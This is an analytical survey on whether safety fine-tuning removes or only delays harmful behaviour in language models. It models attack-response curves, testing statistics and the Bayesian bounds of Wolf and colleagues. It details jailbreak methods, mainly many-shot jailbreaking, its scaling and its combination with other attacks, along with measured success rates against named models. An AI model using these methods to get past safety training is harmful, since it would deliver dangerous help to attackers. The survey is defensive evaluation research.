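# Whether safety fine-tuning removes harmful behaviour or only delays it

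## What safety fine-tuning does and how to read an attack-response curve

Safety fine-tuning is training that developers give a language model after its main training so that it refuses or avoids harmful behaviour. For example, a model that could write a convincing phishing email declines when a user asks for one. But researchers have often overcome these refusals and recovered the harmful behaviour by using longer prompts, more attempts or further training. Measurements are needed to tell whether safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour or only raised the effort needed to reach it. The answer can differ between failure modes, each of which is one kind of harmful behaviour brought out by one kind of attack.

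### Training stages, in-context learning and jailbreaks

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and in doing so acquires most of its knowledge and ability, including the dangerous parts. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out.

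Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. In safety fine-tuning, the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as eliciting and formatting abilities the model already has, more than teaching new ones.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more probable. The reward often comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. This method suits qualities such as harmlessness and tone because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it is hard to write down a single correct answer for them. Preference optimisation uses the same kind of paired choices without a reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference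 optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Current models still go through pretraining first and post-training second. Anthropic reports this order for its Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, and describes the post-training as substantial.

Safety fine-tuning changes little inside the model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and object counted as unsafe, and ran matching checks on Meta's Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method all made small changes to the weights that mainly affected inputs the model represented as unsafe. Jailbreak inputs produced internal activations close to those of safe inputs, so the model treated them as safe. On this account,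 the model keeps its ability to answer harmful requests but filters out those it represents as unsafe, and an attack only needs to avoid triggering that filter.

A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. When a prompt contains worked examples of a task, the model tends to continue the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets models do tasks that nobody trained them on, but attackers can also exploit it, for instance in many-shot jailbreaking, where the prompt contains a long run of examples of harmful answers. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would normally refuse. In the formal definition in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker rewrites a harmful request, the model answers the rewritten version, and a judge decides whether the answer fulfils the original request.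 The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, so it depends on the judge as well as the model.

### Delay and removal

Safety fine-tuning delays a harmful behaviour if an attacker needs more effort to elicit it but can still succeed. It removes the behaviour if bringing it back takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never learned it.

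The second definition needs a comparison, because the number of training steps needed to bring back a harmful behaviour doesn't show on its own whether the behaviour was gone. Suppose a safety-trained model returns to a harmful behaviour after 50 steps of training on harmful examples. If an otherwise similar model that never learned the behaviour also needs 50 steps, the attacker gained nothing from what the first model once knew, and the behaviour was gone. If the second model needs 5,000 steps, the first had kept nearly everything it knew about the behaviour.

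*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sets a stricter standard called true forgetting, which requires the model's outputs and internal representations to match those of a model trained from scratch without the data. The survey describes this as an open challenge for large models. Measuring how much training a model needs to relearn the behaviour is a narrower test, but an experimenter can run it.

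Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built a test case in which he knew beforehand which models held the facts. He taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of invented people. He also retrained each from its base model without the facts about 48 of those people, to serve as never-taught references. He then trained copies of the taught models to stop giving the 48 answers, but froze their lower layers, where the facts were already encoded, so these suppressed models still held the facts.

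Kaleem could not tell suppressed models from never-taught ones by questioning them. Even with reworded questions, the separation (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.51 to 0.58. It rose to 0.65 to 0.80 when he retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half, because the suppressed models recovered more. The size of this gap may not carry over to large models, since the models were tiny, the facts were single words, and the relearning test included only one never-taught model per architecture. The failure of the behavioural test is harder to dismiss, because the suppressed models passed it even though they still contained the facts.

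Whether a model recovers a behaviour quickly or slowly under attack, its recovery needs to be compared with that of a reference model. *UNO* (2025) tested several methods for making image generators stop producing one class of image, then briefly retrained the models to try to bring the class back. On handwritten digits, every treated model regained less of the forgotten class than a reference model retrained without it, but on celebrity faces, every treated model regained more than the reference.

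The reference hardly ever exists for a large chat model, because someone would have to repeat the pretraining without the relevant data. Experiments on such models can therefore show that fine-tuning delayed a harmful behaviour, by eliciting it with a greater attack effort, but they can rarely show that fine-tuning removed it.

### The attack-response curve

An attack budget is the effort that an attacker spends, counted for example in prompt length, attempts, training steps, conversation turns or hours of expert work. An attack-response curve plots attack success, or the likelihood of a harmful answer, against that budget. A simple formula, which pharmacologists use to relate a drug's effect to its dose, gives the usual S-shape:

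success = c / (1 + (x50/x)^h)

Here x is the budget. The ceiling c is the level of success that the curve approaches but does not pass at any budget. The slope h sets how fast success grows as the budget multiplies. The threshold x50 is the budget at which success reaches half its ceiling, which is 50% only when c is 1. Measured curves may not fit the formula exactly, but it is useful here because it has one parameter for each way safety training might change a curve.

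The table starts from x50 = 10, h = 2 and c = 1, and changes one parameter at a time.

| Curve | x50 | h | c | Budget 1 | Budget 10 | Budget 100 | Budget 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting curve | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 50% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 50% | 99.0% |
| Flatter slope | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 24.0% | 50% | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| Lower ceiling | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 10% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

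Raising the threshold only delays harmful behaviour, since every figure in the starting row returns at ten times the budget. How much that delay is worth depends on what the budget measures, because an attacker may find it trivial to make ten times as many automated attempts but much harder to put in ten times as many expert hours.

A flatter curve with the same threshold helps the defender only above that threshold. At budget 100, attack success falls from 99% to 76%, so anyone who tests only there will see an improvement. At budget 1, success rises from 1% to 24%. Casual attackers, who are presumably the most numerous, operate below the threshold and succeed more often than before.

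Only the lower ceiling restrains an attacker with a very large budget, and only for the kind of effort plotted on the horizontal axis. If the attack success rate levels off at 20% over any number of prompts, the model may still comply fully after a little training on harmful examples, so a low ceiling against prompts is not evidence that fine-tuning removed the harmful behaviour.

A test at one budget cannot show whether the threshold, slope or ceiling has changed. For example, a threshold of 56, a slope of 0.5 or a ceiling of 0.77 would each produce 76% success at budget 100, with the other two parameters left at their starting values. The three curves give 99.7%, 90.9% and 77.0% at budget 1,000, and 0.03%, 24% and 0.8% at budget 1. Adding tests at low budgets does not always help. Far below the threshold, success is roughly c × (x/x50)^h, so a fivefold cut in the ceiling is almost indistinguishable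 from a threshold about 2.2 times as high. Separating the two requires tests at budgets where the curve bends.

Measured curves have the same problem. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and recorded the share of harmful requests that yielded at least one harmful answer within N attempts. One attack, which randomly changes the text of a request, did worse than the other at one attempt but better at fifteen. Someone who tested each request only once would have wrongly concluded that the other attack was more dangerous when used by a persistent attacker.

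*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the budget in trillions of arithmetic operations and allowed each attack up to ten queries per request. It tested one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. An attack built on ready-made prompt templates reached 50% success at 9 trillion operations on the base model and at 52 trillion after supervised fine-tuning. The figure then fell to 41 trillion after DPO and to 26 trillion after a final round of reinforcement learning, so the later stages reversed more than half of the gain. Success within ten queries fell from 100% on the base model to 50% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 67% after DPO and 90% after reinforcement learning. Training therefore delayed this attack by a factor of roughly three to six in computation, depending on the stage.

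The same experiments produced curves that cross. In one attack, a second language model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. At small query budgets, this attack succeeded more often on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training than on the original. At larger budgets it succeeded less often, with 75% success at ten queries compared with 98% for the original. A flatter slope could produce this pattern, but a higher threshold or a lower ceiling alone could not, because either one lowers success at every budget.

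The apparent slope also depends on the axes. On a logarithmic budget axis, where each equal step multiplies the budget by ten, raising x50 from 10 to 100 shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. On a linear axis, the same change stretches the curve. The steepness at the midpoint is c × h / (4 × x50), so success there grows by 5 percentage points per extra unit of budget before the change and by 0.5 points after it. On the linear plot, training therefore appears to have flattened the slope tenfold, although h is 2 in both cases.

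Transforming the axes in other ways gives different slopes. Feng and colleagues recount that the straight line researchers often report for repeated attempts appears only after taking the logarithm of the number of attempts and a double logarithm of the success rate. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a defender cares most about the exponent of such a curve and the budget at which its growth changes form. Two models' exponents are comparable only if both fits used the same axes.

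### Zero observed failures and unfinished tests

Many safety tests produce no harmful answers. Suppose a model receives 300 attack attempts and answers none of them harmfully. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1% and the attempts were independent, this result would have a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. It would be even less likely at higher rates, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials with no harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the minimum number of prompts for a 95% upper bound of 1%, and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%.

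An upper bound of 1% per try may be low enough for one user with one question, but an attacker with 1,000 independent tries at that rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test doesn't show that it is. Keeping the same attacker's chance of success below 5% requires a rate per try under about 0.005%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 independent attempts without a failure. For these thresholds, the test must include about 58 times as many attempts as the attack, whatever the attack's size.

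Independence is a strong assumption because test prompts often come in families of near-copies, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the others. By a standard correction that Kaur applies, 300 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. A hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial. The failure rate also depends on the attack procedure as well as the model, so 300 plainly worded requests without a failure put no bound on the rate under a cleverer attack. The attacker's calculation also fails if the 1% is an average over requests with very different failure rates. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't change its chance of success.

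Published rates of 0% are often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' evaluation reports and noted that a reported 0%, without a denominator or a rounding rule, does not establish a count of zero. The units also vary. One report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, so neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts can be treated as the number of independent trials.

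When a test ends before any failure, statisticians call the result a censored observation. If a model withstands 300 attempts and the tester stops, the number of attempts to its first failure is "more than 300". The same idea applies to a threshold that a test never reached. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation needed for 50% success as infinite whenever ten queries were not enough. They did so for Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, although the prompt-rewriting attack had reached 42% success when the queries ran out. A few more queries might have brought it to 50%. Reading the entry as infinity would treat a probable delay as a permanent limit on the attack's success. Leaving it out of an average would make the model look weaker than it was, because only the runs in which the attack reached the threshold would remain. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the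 time until an event, keeps the entry as a lower limit on the computation needed.

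## Many-shot jailbreaking: whether training changes the threshold or the slope

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how safety training changes the relationship between the number of harmful examples in a prompt and the likelihood of a harmful answer. Training increased the number of examples an attacker needed, but it did not reduce the rate at which further examples made a harmful answer more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, later reduced that rate in a small open-weight model. They tested the model only with attacks about as long as those in its training data, so the two results may be compatible.

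### The attack and its success rates

A many-shot prompt contains invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. The basic attack needs API access, because the consumer chat products of the time did not let users insert made-up dialogue into the conversation history.

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B with up to 256 examples, although Llama 2 could read only 4,096 tokens and so took fewer. They used requests for help with misuse, yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour. The misuse requests, which the team put to Claude 2.0, gave these attack success rates:

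| Type of request | 4 examples | 16 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0% | 0% | 13.7% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| Deceptive | 0.4% | 5.9% | 36.7% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Discriminatory | 0.4% | 2.0% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0% | 0.4% | 31.3% | 39.8% | 57.4% |

A tester who stopped at four examples would have recorded a success rate below 1% in every row. The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length, so the data don't show a ceiling. Insults appeared with far fewer examples, in more than half of the answers at around 8 examples and in more than 90% at 256.

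Another part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests against Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack in the HarmBench results had reached 2%.

### The power law and its three parameters

Success rates near zero are hard to compare, so Anil and colleagues also measured how probable the model found a given harmful answer. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 0.69 for 50%, and close to 0 when the answer is nearly certain, so low values are bad for the defender. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

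mean negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

With one example the value is C + K, so a higher C makes the harmful answer less likely at the start. The exponent α sets how much each further example helps the attacker, since every doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C setting the intercept and α the steepness. K is the level the value approaches as the attacker adds examples. Training that raises C therefore raises the threshold of the attack, training that lowers α flattens its slope, and training that raises K limits how likely the attack can make the harmful answer.

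K is harder to interpret when the answer is a piece of writing. The measurement uses one exact wording, but even a fully compliant model could word its answer in many ways, so K would be above zero even without any resistance from safety training. On the insult questions, for example, the plotted values are still above about 100 even when there are enough examples for Claude 2.0 to insult the user more than half the time. Yes/no questions largely avoid this problem.

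The table starts from a yes/no question with K = 0, α = 0.2, and C set so that the harmful answer reaches a probability of 50% at 100 examples. It then changes one parameter at a time.

| Case | Probability at 1 example | Probability at 100 | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 17.5% | 50% | 100 |
| C raised by 20% | 12.4% | 43.5% | 249 |
| α halved to 0.1 | 17.5% | 33.3% | 10,000 |
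| K raised from 0 to 1 | 6.4% | 18.4% | never reached |

With K = 0, the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a level L is (C/L)^(1/α). If α is 0.2, raising C by 20% multiplies that number by 1.2^5, or about 2.5, whatever it was before. Halving α doubles the exponent 1/α, which squares the number. An attack that needed 100 examples would therefore need about 249 after the first change and 10,000 after the second. The longest misuse prompts averaged about 340 tokens per example, so 249 examples would take about 85,000 tokens and 10,000 would take 3.4 million. A model with a context window (the most text it can read at once) of a million tokens could read only the first prompt.

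A higher C also helps less when α is larger. The same 20% rise multiplies the number of examples needed by about 6.2 if α is 0.1, but by only 1.6 if α is 0.4. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher exponents, at least on many tasks, so the same proportional rise in C would protect them less.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" found similar power laws when the examples in the prompt showed harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. This suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which one theory describes as Bayesian inference from the examples. If so, training a model to ignore harmful examples might also make it worse at learning from useful ones.

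### What training changed

The first mitigation experiments measured the curve at several points during both ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept, C, rose as training went on, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt held few examples, but the exponent did not fall. One caption in the paper describes the intercept as decreasing, but the main text reports an increase, and only an increase fits the lower probability of harm mentioned in the same caption.

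Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, which would shift the measured likelihoods without making the model safer. Anil and colleagues tested this by rescaling the model's output probabilities over a range of settings. The best setting lowered the intercept only slightly, much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so a change in concentration could not explain most of the rise.

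The researchers next trained the model on the attack itself, using a supervised dataset of prompts with one to ten examples in which the final answer was always benign. The example questions, the example answers and the final request could each be harmful or harmless. Training used about 1.07 billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 examples. C rose again, while the exponent hardly changed. The model started out less likely to give a harmful answer, but a run of harmful examples still made one more likely.

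The same training did flatten the in-context learning curve for prompts full of benign answers, though that curve posed no danger. After enough training, further benign examples no longer made a benign answer more likely, because the model already gave such answers without them.

For the reinforcement learning version, the team replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. C rose, but the exponent did not change. Using the attack in up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference. The paper's conference version describes the trained model as a smaller Claude 2.0, while Anil and colleagues' preprint calls it Claude Instant.

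K did not shift noticeably in any of these experiments, so by the definitions used here, training delayed the behaviour. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, likewise concludes that fine-tuning against the attack "merely delayed the jailbreak".

The evidence that the exponent did not change is a set of plotted trends without error bars, so a small fall could have gone unnoticed. Such a fall would not have helped the defender much. If α fell from 0.2 to 0.18, an attack that had needed 100 examples would need about 167. If α had halved, the change would have been much easier to see, since 30 examples would then reduce the first term of the law by 29% instead of 49%.

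Anil and colleagues allowed that a qualitatively different fine-tuning method might do better, but said it would have to lower the exponent or raise K.

### Context limits and combined attacks

Anil and colleagues thought that raising C might still be enough for deployed models, because their context is bounded and may be too short for the number of examples needed to overcome the increase. On logarithmic axes the intercept is log C, and each unit added to it multiplies the number of examples needed by a constant factor. If α is 0.2 and the logarithm is natural, that factor is e^5, or about 148.

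The required increase in C depends on the length of the context window. At 340 tokens per example, a million-token window holds about 2,900 examples. To move the threshold from 100 examples to 2,900 with α = 0.2, training would have to almost double C. For a window of ten million tokens, it would have to roughly triple C. According to Anthropic, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024. A safeguard that is adequate for one version of a product may therefore fail when the next version accepts longer inputs, even if its safety training is just as good.

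Attackers can also lower C. Anil and colleagues combined the many-shot prompt with an attack that sets the model's instruction-following against its safety training, and the success rate rose at every prompt length they tested. If a combination cuts C by a third at α = 0.2, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of about 7.6. If a defence had raised the threshold from 100 examples to 700, the combined attack would lower it to about 92.

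Combining the attack with a suffix that the team had optimised by computer search worked less well. The suffix made harmful answers far more likely when the prompt held no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. The team suspected that its effect depended on its position in the text. Relabelling the speakers in the examples changed the intercept without much changing the slope. This seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had covered the standard labels better than the new ones.

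*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a later paper on repeated attempts with random variations of a prompt, reports a larger gain from combining attacks. Adding many-shot examples to this method reached the same success rate 28 times faster on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success over repeated attempts also follows a power law, so an attacker can trade prompt length against the number of tries, and a context limit restricts only prompt length.

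### Defences that change the prompt

Developers can also alter the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0 against attacks of 8 to 205 examples. The first put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attacker's text, and it lowered attack success at 205 examples only from 61% to 54%. The second placed a warning before and after the text, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. This lowered success at the same length from 61% to 2%, and success stayed low with fewer examples.

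According to the paper's main text, these figures are for deceptive requests, but according to its appendix, the 256 test questions were drawn from all the misuse categories. The 61% baseline fits the appendix better, because in the earlier test Claude 2.0 answered 73% of deceptive requests at 205 examples, and the average over the four categories was 59%.

The warning protected against the longest attack far better than the refusals did. Unlike training, though, it protects a model only where the developer controls what the model reads, so a person running an open-weight model can leave it out. The experiment did not measure how many legitimate requests the warned model would refuse, or include attackers who knew about the warning and adapted to it.

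The refusals may have had a weak effect partly because of their position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed a single harmful question and its refusal after the attacker's final request. They report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot and related attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One refusal close to the start of the model's answer may protect the model more than 20 refusals followed by a long run of harmful examples.

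### A flatter slope on Llama-3.1-8B

Panickssery, who had also worked on the 2024 experiments, and Ackerman fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts. They adjusted all of the model's weights in a single pass over the data. Each attack prompt contained 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults and ended with a refusal or a civil reply. The other prompts were ordinary conversations and a small set of number-sequence puzzles intended to preserve in-context learning.

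The researchers tested the result on 100 target questions per dataset, using 0 to 48 examples, except for one dataset that allowed only 28. Two of the three sets of harmful questions came from sources not used in training. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the developer strips out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker must imitate a conversation with invented labels.

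Each slope below is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood per token for each doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means more examples made the harmful answer more likely. The last two columns give the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the maximum number of examples, with the standard markers in place.

| Test set | Slope: sanitisation only | Slope: fine-tuning only | Slope: both | Inappropriate: untuned | Inappropriate: fine-tuned |
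|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 (source used in training) | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful questions 2 (new source) | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful questions 3 (new source) | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 | 21% | 4% |
| Insults (source used in training) | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 | 96% | 0% |

The confidence intervals on these slopes are ±0.001 or ±0.002. On three of the four sets, fine-tuning brought the slope to about zero or above, so within the tested range the attacker gained nothing from a longer prompt. The effect carried over to the two new sources of questions, which makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised particular requests. On the first set, the slope remained clearly negative.

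Sanitisation alone almost eliminated harmful answers on all three sets of harmful questions, although the slopes there stayed negative. It worked less well against insults. The untuned model still gave inappropriate replies to 73% of those prompts by the same judge's scoring, and fine-tuning cut this to 1%.

The fine-tuned model kept its ability to learn from harmless examples. In one test, it matched the original model at inferring a labelling rule from examples alone. It also refused fewer legitimate requests than the original. These results weaken the worry that flattening the slope must impair useful in-context learning, at least for this model and these tasks. The main side effect was a change of style in long harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's replies in direct comparisons.

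In another version, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the harmful answers inside the attack prompts, hoping this would help it better distinguish a fake assistant from its own role. This training flattened the slopes remarkably well, and the model's responses looked good in tests. But they abandoned the method as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour itself.

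### How far the flatter slope extends

Since the slope on the first question set remained negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples the attack would need to work again. They assumed that jailbreaks start at a negative log-likelihood of about 1.0 per token, which is 0 on a logarithmic scale. With 48 examples, the fine-tuned model was at 0.03 on this scale, and the value fell by 0.011 each time the number of examples doubled. At that rate, it would reach 0 after 2.7 more doublings, at about 320 examples. They give the figure as roughly 2^8, or 256 examples, which is about 32,000 tokens.

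The estimate is very sensitive to the level at which jailbreaks begin. Under sanitisation, the untuned model was at −0.06 with 48 examples and still answered 99 of 100 requests appropriately. If the fine-tuned model also resisted jailbreaks until it reached −0.06, the attack would need about 14,000 examples instead of 320. The attack formats differ, so −0.06 may not be the right level either, but a small error in the level shifts the projected threshold more when the slope is flatter.

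They describe 32,000 tokens as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The projected attack would fit in a prompt of that length, so the context window does not protect the model, and an experimenter could check the projection directly.

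Length is also the most likely reason for the disagreement with Anil and colleagues. Their targeted training used at most 10 examples and their tests used up to 30, so the model had to generalise to attacks up to three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples and tested on no more than 48, so their model never faced an attack longer than those in its training. But the experiments also used different models, training data and mixtures of tasks, and neither varied the training length while holding everything else fixed. The later paper also averages the log-likelihood per token, but this should matter less because dividing by answer length mostly changes C rather than the exponent.

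A curve can also look flat over a short range without having a smaller exponent. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fitted some of their data with a modified law:

mean negative log-likelihood = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The extra parameter n_c is roughly the number of examples at which the decline begins. Suppose K is 0 and α is 0.2. If n_c is 1, going from 0 to 48 examples lowers the negative log-likelihood by 54%. If n_c is 500, the same increase lowers it by only 1.8%, which could easily be mistaken for no decline, but going from 0 to 10,000 examples lowers it by 46%. Training that raised n_c from 1 to 500 would therefore appear to remove the slope in a test of 48 examples, even though it had only delayed the decline.

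Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the likelihood of harm might begin to rise more steeply beyond the lengths they tested. They reply that the earlier experiments found no such change of slope at hundreds of examples. This reply is weak, because those experiments did not test a model trained their way at such lengths. They also reply that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it appeared. That is plausible, but a developer would then have to extend the training whenever the context window grew.

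### Tests on newer long-context models

Kim and colleagues found less regular curves when they tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, ran each experiment five times with the examples in a different order each time, and measured attack success instead of the likelihood of a given answer. When the prompt began with a malicious instruction, success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, then rose again near the maximum length. With a safe instruction, the main effect was the rise near the maximum length.

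The total length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it. Harmless examples, and even meaningless text, often worked about as well as harmful examples, and on Llama models sometimes better. In-context learning of a harmful pattern cannot fully explain this. A model fine-tuned specifically to resist long runs of harmful answers may therefore still become less reliable when the prompt is long for some other reason. Ackerman and Panickssery's judges did find appropriate responses after long harmless conversations, but those tests stayed within 8,192 tokens.

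These results show that the 2024 power law, which was fitted to likelihoods, cannot by itself predict attack success on every newer model. They do not refute the law, because a model can assign steadily higher probability to one particular harmful answer while its overall rate of compliance rises and falls, especially if a malicious instruction also affects that rate.

Chen and colleagues recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a harmful request while increasing the number of harmful examples before it from 1 to 16. With one example, the activations lay among those of other harmful requests. As examples were added, the activations moved step by step towards the region of benign requests, and at 16 they lay entirely on the benign side. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that jailbreak inputs resemble safe ones internally, and adds that the resemblance grows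 with the number of harmful examples.

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of malicious fine-tuning, in which each example acts like a small training step on harmful data. This explanation is less well supported than the measured drift itself. Their derivation is an approximation, and it doesn't explain why the drift grows with prompt length. It averages the effects of the N examples instead of adding them, so the predicted drift would stay about the same size as N increased unless the effective learning rate also rose.

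Neither of these measurements shows whether safety training has changed C, α or K in newer models. Estimating those parameters requires the probability that a model assigns to a chosen answer, and outside users cannot get this probability for many closed models. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google's models out of their comparison for this reason. The developers of such models are in the best position to repeat the 2024 experiment on them.

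## Why making a behaviour rarer need not put it out of reach

Safety training can make a harmful answer a thousand times less likely, but an attacker may be able to cancel out that change by adding fewer than twenty examples to the prompt, if the model treats the examples as evidence about what its next answer should look like. All versions of this argument, from a two-line calculation to a published theorem, rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

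### A model with two hypotheses

Suppose a language model predicts each answer as if the assistant in the text either complies with harmful requests or refuses them. Let ε be the odds of compliance against refusal before the model reads any examples. Suppose also that a harmful example is r times as probable from a complying assistant as from a refusing one. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by r, so after n examples

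odds = ε × r^n

The odds are even when r^n = 1/ε, which gives

n = ln(1/ε) / ln r

With r = 1.5 and ε at one in a thousand, the attacker needs about 17 examples. Cutting ε to one in a million raises the number to about 34, and cutting it to one in a billion raises it to about 51. Each thousandfold cut adds about 17 examples.

Weakening the evidence in each example does more to hinder an attacker than making the behaviour rarer. If r were 1.1, the attacker would need about 72 examples to elicit a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand, and 145 for one with a probability of one in a million. If r were 1, no number of examples would be enough.

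The harmful behaviour also appears abruptly. With r = 1.5 and ε at one in a million, the probability of compliance is 0.006% after 10 examples, 1.1% after 23, 49% after 34 and 99% after 45.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, derive the same rule but allow a model in its harmful mode to give a harmful answer only some of the time, which puts a ceiling on the curve. They tested seven models. In text attacks, success on GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with no harmful examples to 29% with 4, 36% with 8 and 47% with 12. On Gemini 3.5, it rose from 19% to 38%, 40% and 51% with the same numbers of examples.

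Almost any account of in-context learning would predict a rise, so the shape of the curve is a better test. If every example carried equal evidence and the ceiling were 100%, each group of four would add the same amount to the log-odds. On GPT-5.4, the first four examples added 1.2 and the next eight added less than 0.8. Later examples may carry less evidence, but a lower ceiling or averaging over easy and hard requests could also flatten the curve.

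### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a given behaviour, and treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a harmful component with weight w and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w. The theorem has three conditions:

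- The weight w is above zero.
- The components are distinguishable: in text drawn from the harmful component, each new sentence is on average more probable under that component than under the well-behaved one, by more than β in log probability.
- After every possible prompt, the harmful component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ.

Under these conditions, for any small tolerance t, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + t. Its length in sentences is

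(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/t) + ln 4)

Here w corresponds to ε and β to ln r. The required length depends only on the logarithm of 1/w, so making the harmful component a million times rarer adds 13.8/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama models, which would add 0.7 to 2.8 sentences. They estimated w at about one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion.

Other defences in the paper also delay the attack only to a limited extent. If the developer puts a fixed safety prompt before the user's text, the attack must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. If the developer samples several answers and releases the best-behaved one, the attack must grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With β = 5, a thousand samples add 1.4 sentences to the attack.

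To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable views and used it as a stand-in for the harmful component. They fed its sentences to the original chat model. The chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from its output probabilities on the same kind of prompt.

This confirmation is weak because nobody can extract a model's real components and the estimate came from the same experiment. The prompt's format also mattered. The chat model produced the harmful behaviour when the sentences were separated by the markers that Llama 2 uses around a user's turn, but not when they were separated by ordinary separators.

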